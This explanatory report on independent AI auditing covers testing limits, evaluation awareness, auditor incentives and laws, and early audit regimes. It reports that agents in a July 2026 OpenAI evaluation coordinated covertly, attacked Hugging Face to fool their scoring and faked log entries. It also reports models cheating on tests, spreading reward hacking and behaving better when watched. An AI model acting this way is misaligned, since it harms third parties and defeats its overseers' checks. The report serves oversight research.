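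Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but repeating a variant adds less information than testing a new scenario. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12% of similar ones. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1%, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but much weaker evidence about the order of the models near the top.

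### When the tests differ from real use

The bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks, or 10,000 a day, involve folders shared between two companies, and the auditor never tested such a folder. If the agent fails at half of these tasks, there are 5,000 failures a day, five times the bound. The auditor would still have seen 3,000 clean runs, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal the failures.

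Small differences between a test and real use can have large effects. The AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models would admit to being an AI when asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A tester who used a single wording could easily have ranked the models wrongly.

Agents that work in teams are harder to audit, because most tests examine one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had succeeded. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An auditor who tested agents one at a time would measure a rate close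 to the 2%. The auditor couldn't multiply that rate by the number of agents to estimate cheating across a network, because one agent's cheating makes others more likely to cheat.

Criminals also keep trying until a request works and then reuse it, rather than choosing requests at random. In one tally of Gray Swan's public contests, where volunteers try to break through models' safeguards, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success. The average is a poor guide to what the best participants could do, and an auditor who wants to find out has to hire someone equally good.

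### Results that go out of date

The 3,000 clean runs are evidence only about the version of the agent the auditor tested. If the developer changes the model, its tools or its filters, then strictly speaking the auditor has to start the count again from zero, unless they have a reason to think the change makes no difference.

Test results can change within weeks. On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that the new OpenAI model made unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier models. About nine weeks later, Gray Swan published a tracker on which a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of all. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between. But AISI had switched off the filters that block such attacks and had asked the model to hack,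 whereas Gray Swan used ordinary tasks, so the same model could have produced both results.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit opinions lapse when the facts behind them change. Under that rule, an auditor might certify the office agent only for a named version, with web access off and a particular filter on. Anyone could then see when the finding had lapsed, but someone would still have to repeat the audit.

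Giving evaluators continuing access is a good way to keep audit findings from becoming outdated, at least at companies that agree to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. An evaluator inside the company can ask about a new model before its release and rerun automated tests on each version with little effort. Continuing access is less useful if managers do nothing about the problems evaluators find.

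### Measuring the wrong thing

A large, recent and realistic test can still measure something other than the risk. NIST has found agents that solved programming tasks by looking up information they were not supposed to have, so their scores partly measured skill at finding answers rather than at programming. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important ways AI causes harm.

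The problem is worst for the risk that AI systems escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science.

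Testers can partly address cheating by planting loopholes in the test and having software detect when an agent exploits them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a set of programming tasks. This avoids relying on human or AI reviewers, who can both be unreliable, but it only measures how often agents use the planted loopholes. An agent that cheats in another way may still get a clean result.

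Companies can also learn to pass audits without becoming safer. They can train a model on the auditor's questions or tailor their records. For example, a company that expects the auditor to ask for minutes of its safety meetings can keep excellent minutes even if the meetings are short. Brundage and colleagues list the danger that audits become a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems for AI auditing.

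Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, although developers can still prepare for the general type of scenario. Secrecy doesn't help much against tailored records, because every company knows that auditors look for minutes of meetings. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen their scope when something looks odd. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, stresses access to people. In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An engineer who attended the meetings can say whether anybody ever changed a decision there, so interviews are probably the best defence against tailored records. They also make the audit depend more on the auditor's judgement,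 so two auditors may reach different conclusions.

### Models that notice the test

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded "I think you're testing me" during a test for political flattery. This is a problem for auditors if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

Some evidence suggests that models misbehave less when they recognise that they are being evaluated. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an experiment on a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed passages in which the model noted that it was being evaluated, and decreased when they inserted such passages.

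Models may also respond to who the auditor is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some models behave differently when they think the user is a well-known AI researcher. For instance, they are less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but they are harder to spot in newer models, whose reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone.

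Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. For a product already on sale, they can take a random sample of real conversations, which also means the rule of three properly applies because the sample resembles real use. Customers may object to strangers reading their conversations, however. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the study on recognising users, is less convinced, because such samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no real conversations to sample, and a catastrophic failure may not turn up in any sample until it is too late. Unannounced sampling is therefore a good way to check for common failures after release, but not for rare disasters.

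Asking the model afterwards isn't a reliable alternative. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI found that all five models it examined took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. When testers later asked the models about the shortcuts, the models called them wrong less than half the time.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents had to break into practice targets. It had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products and intended each agent to work alone. But about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

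The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it. The incident is a strong argument for including internal models in audits, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. But internal prototypes change quickly, and auditors cannot ask about a prototype if they don't know it exists.

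Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised OpenAI's report, describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using such a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended.

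The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### What METR could examine

OpenAI then invited in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days on its premises over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

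METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, which OpenAI had not intended. The agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their assignment. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to the report.

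METR's investigation covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded four questions from the investigation: how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, the extent of the damage, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were good enough. METR could not run tests on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents, but METR's findings are not evidence that the new monitoring works.

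The outsiders could not read all the records in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had faked some entries in more than 7% of them. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but an auditor who draws a random sample of logs normally assumes that nobody has tampered with them.

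OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the report said so. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editing decisions. Still, its complaints about gaps in the evidence led OpenAI to invite it back twice and supply much fuller records. The resulting report provides good evidence about what the agents did that week and why, but much less about whether something similar could happen again.

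### Would an annual audit have found the weakness first?

An audit probably would not have caught the problem. About six weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the start of the evaluation in July, so an audit on a random date that year would have had roughly a one in nine chance of falling in that period. The auditor would also have needed permission to look at internal evaluations, and would have had to find the right alert in the logs.

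Even then, an auditor checking compliance could have criticised OpenAI only if it had broken a rule. If its rules required staff to review security alerts, they complied by reviewing the alert of 27 June. Their mistake was deciding to carry on, and judging that decision requires an audit of adequacy.

But some weaknesses probably existed before May, and an audit at any time of year might have revealed them. The auditor could have staged an escape by an agent and timed how long staff took to stop it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into another company, so it would presumably have done badly in this test. A thorough compliance audit might include one, but only if the company had promised to detect and stop escapes.

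Outsiders had given a general warning. In its spring assessment of four developers, including OpenAI, METR had called a small "rogue deployment" plausible and, according to The Decoder, documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour. The warning did not identify the weakness in this evaluation or prevent the attack.

After the attack, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI would then have recorded the message board in May, and an evaluator with continuing access could have asked in June why agents could still use it. This would have given OpenAI a better chance of preventing the attack than a yearly audit would. It would still have needed someone with the authority to stop the evaluation, and the staff who looked at the alert in June chose not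 to stop it.

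## Who may audit, and does it matter who pays the auditor?

An audit is only useful if the auditor can find problems and is willing to report them. Laws on AI auditors deal mainly with competence and the more obvious conflicts of interest. They let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as companies do in most industries. In a randomised experiment in India, pollution auditors working under a different arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit.

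### Who decides that an auditor is qualified?

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certifier, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. The accreditation body's assessors read the certifier's procedures and files, and watch its auditors at work with a client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems. For example, a certifier that has advised a company on its management system normally has to wait two years before certifying it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what the audit team needs to know.

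Accreditation under these standards shows that a firm can audit a management system, but not that it can tell whether a virology test is too easy or get past a model's filters. The developer still pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body, so the certifier and the accreditation body each take money from the organisation they check.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors in California, and a companion law, SB 813 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any accreditations it holds, and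 a written procedure that refers to the standards it uses. There is no exam, and the state must say on the register that a listing is not an endorsement.

The register will probably be more useful for removing bad auditors than for identifying good ones. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state agency that runs the register can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator could re-examine an old audit after an accident.

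AB 1405 also has rules on independence. A firm that designed a developer's release procedure may not audit that procedure. Audit firms may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the developer in the matter under audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer later still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead.

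The agency expected a 2025 version of the register to cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small non-profit might not.

SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, whom it calls IVOs, as the FRONTIER Act does. By January 2028 the same agency must publish the criteria for this status and procedures for withdrawing it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups to help identify suitable standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers are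 the IVOs' likely customers, so the agency will have to watch for the same industry influence that critics see in the European standards committees.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Some may do so anyway, because a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system must treat an audit under the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a permanent commission to write one set of standards for minimum legal compliance and another for safety well beyond it. The final law includes neither the commission nor the second set of standards.

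Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the strictest scheme. An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that developers correct their weaknesses, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary of Commerce, with advice from expert panels, could grant the licence only after finding the whole plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

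The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, for example, its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to list every conceivable weakness in case one matters later. But if only two or three firms held licences, the government might hesitate to revoke one.

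It is also hard for an IVO to be independent of the industry that provides its income. The bill addresses this through funding disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules, which the Under Secretary would write. Only IVOs would need a licence, so the firms that do the annual compliance audits would not need an official's prior approval.

### Does Illinois require a profession that doesn't exist?

The Illinois law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's register may not open until a year later.

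Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that the state's law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, have relevant experience and share no financial interest with the developer, but no licence exists, and no board admits or disciplines auditors. They consider this a normal stage. Underwriters Laboratories, for instance, began in 1894 when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products. The two founded an AI assurance company, so they have an interest in the profession's growth.

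NetChoice and other technology trade groups used a similar point to oppose the law, arguing that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak because the 2028 start gives everyone time to prepare. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* reports that the Business Software Alliance raised a milder concern about the bill of that name, which was that the auditing industry was still developing and audits were costly.

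Few firms can both audit a company's conduct and test its models, but the shortage of qualified people is exaggerated. Accounting firms know how to check a company's conduct against its written rules and sign an opinion. Specialist evaluators such as METR know how to test models and have already reviewed several developers' safety arguments. A joint team could do both. Desai says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something the other lacks, and points to a new joint offering for AI agents from the American accountants' institute and the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. The offering combines an accountant's examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests.

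The number of auditors needed is also small, because few companies train frontier models. If ten developers each bought the cheapest of the four audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, at $300,000–600,000, the market would be worth $3–6 million a year. A few competent teams could do that work by 2028. But a market that small will not support many competitors, and the auditors would have to recruit the same people that developers hire at very high salaries.

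Conflicts of interest reduce the supply of auditors further. Malackowski and Malackowski note that many evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would examine. They say the Illinois law forbids this, but the law bars a shared financial interest, and a joint research project need not involve one. It is harder to say whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, counts as a shared financial interest, and someone will have to decide.

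The bill in Congress would allow for the shortage by giving the largest developers a year to hire an IVO, starting when the government licenses the first one with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were. The delay is a sensible way to avoid requiring audits that nobody can carry out, although the first IVO might have room for only one client.

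### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its water and air pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Many auditors invented the figures. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the 40,000 or so it would have cost to take and analyse the samples at a typical textile plant.

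The system already had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified the auditors every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

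- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

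Near the end of the second year, the researchers also secretly re-checked a sample of plants in the old system, which let them compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old system, false reports were common. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The independent engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. An auditor who reports a figure just under the limit attracts less attention than one who reports a suspiciously low figure. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

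Under the new system, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating continued, as auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the independent readings.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Since the same firms behaved differently, the improvement came from their incentives, not from better auditors. This is probably the most important finding for AI, where lawmakers have put much of their effort into choosing qualified firms.

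The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary) lower in the new system than in the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the researchers found no clear effect on air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

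The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened to close plants or had their electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were less than one and a half times the limit. More honest auditing therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was willing to act on the reports.

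Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They also could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, which suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but other things may have changed at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, so nobody knows whether plants or auditors would eventually have learned to influence the engineers who did the re-checks.

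### Evidence from factories and quality certificates

Studies of other audits point in the same direction but are less conclusive. Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers to check for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, according to a later summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when members of the team had visited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

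Nobody assigned the auditors at random or re-checked the factories, so part of the pattern may have innocent explanations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the second visit. But the finding on training is useful, because there is no obvious reason to send less trained auditors to better factories. In a companion paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when auditors were highly trained and the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach. Suppliers also improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure.

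The closest parallel to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is an ISO 9001 certificate, which covers quality management. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that had adopted the standard with similar companies that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

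This is reasonable evidence that certified companies do better commercially, although well-managed companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. It is much weaker evidence that they are safer, since the effect on safety was small even though injuries are easy to count. An AI developer that has its management system certified may likewise become better organised without its models becoming much less dangerous.

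### Arthur Andersen and TÜV Rheinland

Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron show how a competent auditor can miss or ignore a serious problem. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and in 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to how Enron kept its books, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

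The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen's collapse to show that an auditor puts its reputation at stake. The case also shows the limits of reputation as a safeguard, since Andersen had a great deal to lose and still let Enron influence who checked Enron's accounts. The partners in charge of the account had more to gain from keeping the client than from protecting colleagues in other cities.

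Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The act also put auditors of listed companies under a new non-profit regulator. As Duflo and colleagues recount, the regulator decides who may perform these audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change their auditor regularly, but Congress did not agree. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors.

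The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory regularly but announced its visits, and staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. By the time the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

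PIP's purchase records, or a test of a finished implant, could have exposed the fraud. But in 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records. They had to take such steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent, and EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers.

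The same trick is possible with software. A developer that knows when the auditor is coming can supply a version of the model with stricter filters than the one its customers use. The auditor might notice this by comparing the two versions, but would not notice it by reading only the documents.

### From pollution meters to AI models

Duflo and colleagues believe that the basic problem in every market for third-party audits is that auditors need to please the companies they report on. This part of their argument applies to AI, because an auditor with three or four possible clients has a strong reason to keep each of them, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. A concentrated market may also help a little, because everyone would hear about a bad audit, but Duflo and colleagues note that concentration did not keep American auditors reliable.

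The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap, fraudulent reports of physical measurements. An AI auditor is more likely to be tempted to accept a narrow scope, describe a weak test as "reasonable" or leave a worrying detail out of the summary, and nobody can show that such a report is false by taking another reading. The experiment is a good guide to the parts of an AI audit that resemble pollution readings, such as whether staff ran a test or what score a particular version of the model gets, but it is only suggestive for judgements about whether safeguards are adequate.

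AI auditors can also depend on developers for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, yet concern about future invitations affected how it edited its report. An auditor paid from a public fund would have the same worry if developers could decide whom to let in. An AI version of the Gujarat system would therefore have to give the assigned auditor a legal right of access.

The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could close them. The White House Accord has no such sanction, so more honest auditing under it might change very little.

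### What could lawmakers change?

There are several ways to make AI auditors less dependent on developers, but current laws and bills make little use of them.

| Option | What it would do | Main cost for AI | Use in Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor | Several firms need security clearance and time to learn about each developer | None |
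| Pooled fees | Pay auditors from a fund to which all developers contribute | A public body has to set the price, and auditors will skimp if it is too low | None; SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act ban some fees that depend on the result |
| Re-checks | Have a second team repeat part of the work | More fees, and more people with access to secrets | FRONTIER Act: officials may order them |
| Rotation | Limit how long one auditor can keep a client | Loss of knowledge about the company, and few replacements | None |
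| Liability | Make auditors pay for harm caused by careless work | Costly insurance, and fewer firms willing to audit | FRONTIER Act largely exempts IVOs |

Re-checks would be the easiest to introduce. With ten developers, re-checking one audit in five would mean only two a year, so re-checking a sample of findings in every audit would be better. For instance, a second team could rerun 40 of the 200 virology questions on the same version of the model and read the emails behind one release decision. If this took a fifth of the original work, it would add about $200,000 to a $1 million audit. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, which OpenAI did not do for METR after the Hugging Face attack.

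The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. The power is useful, but the bill doesn't make such checks routine or require a different IVO to do them. In Gujarat, auditors knew that someone would re-check one reading in five. An IVO that expected a re-check only after a scandal would have less reason to be careful.

Random assignment would do more to change auditors' incentives but is harder to arrange. A new auditor might need months to understand a frontier developer, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client takes a long time. A government could license four or five auditors, assign each developer a new one every three years, and let the developer object only on specified grounds, such as a conflict of interest or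 a security risk. This would not work well until there were enough licensed firms, so 2028 is probably too early.

Another solution is to replace the market with a single independent or semi-independent body that would test AI systems, which is among the proposals that the Center for Democracy and Technology lists. Developers could not shop around, and the body could build up expertise that small firms would struggle to match. But its mistakes would affect every developer, and there would be no second auditor to notice them.

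Pooled fees are simpler. Developers could pay a levy in proportion to their spending on AI, and a public agency could use the money to pay the auditors. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee for large developers to cover the cost of registering them, so the government would have a way to collect the levy. But a common fund is not enough if developers still choose their auditors, because they could choose lenient ones.

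Rotating auditors also looks weak on its own. The old system in Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a client, but they still falsified more than a quarter of their readings, since the next client also wanted a good report. The factory studies suggest that sending new people helps somewhat, and an audit firm can do that while keeping the client.

Liability could make auditors more careful without changing who hires them, but the FRONTIER Act tightly limits it. If a catastrophe happened after a licensed IVO had assessed the model, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all, however careless the assessment had been.

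Some protection is reasonable, because no small audit firm could pay for a disaster on that scale, and few would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them. But lawmakers could protect auditors by capping damages, for example at ten times the audit fee, and still make them pay something for gross negligence. With near-total immunity, the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence, which the government would find hard to impose if no other IVO could take over its clients.

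## What have the first compulsory AI audits produced?

Illinois's audits of frontier developers have not begun, but two older laws make companies hire outside auditors for their AI systems. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The first of those reports came out in late 2024. Under both laws, companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat's old system.

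### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,500 a day.

The audit consists mostly of arithmetic. Suppose hiring software passes 60 of 120 male applicants and 36 of 90 female applicants on to a recruiter. The selection rate is 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial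 and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but the law does not require it for age or disability.

As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software had a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing the figure, although the employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad figures, which would lead employers to choose fairer software. This can work only if applicants can find the audits.

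### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

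The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but that doesn't prove those employers broke the law. An employer may not use such software, or may still be looking for an auditor. The students may also have overlooked a report, since employers put them in many different places, including page footers and lists of frequently asked questions.

The main difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives the software's score half the weight and splits the rest between experience and a writing test needs an audit, but it wouldn't need one if it weighted all three equally. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights.

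Twenty-three of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad audit. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In interviews reported by Wright and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the software in the city.

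### How much do the published audits reveal?

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios employers had published were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits collected up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The first result counts ratios and the second counts audits, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one.

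Both figures leave out applicants whose sex or race the employer does not know. Suppose 30 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all 30 were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the software selected them all, the women's selection rate would be 55%. Women would then have the highest selection rate, and so a ratio of 1, and the men's ratio would be about 0.91.

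This is a serious problem, since 83% of the audits lacked data on some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, which they consider unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%.

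Auditors may use data from outside the employer. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same software, even if little of it is the employer's own. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to have published results from the same underlying analysis. About 16% of reports used test data instead of real applications, so they did not measure how the software treats real people. In at least one of these, the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function.

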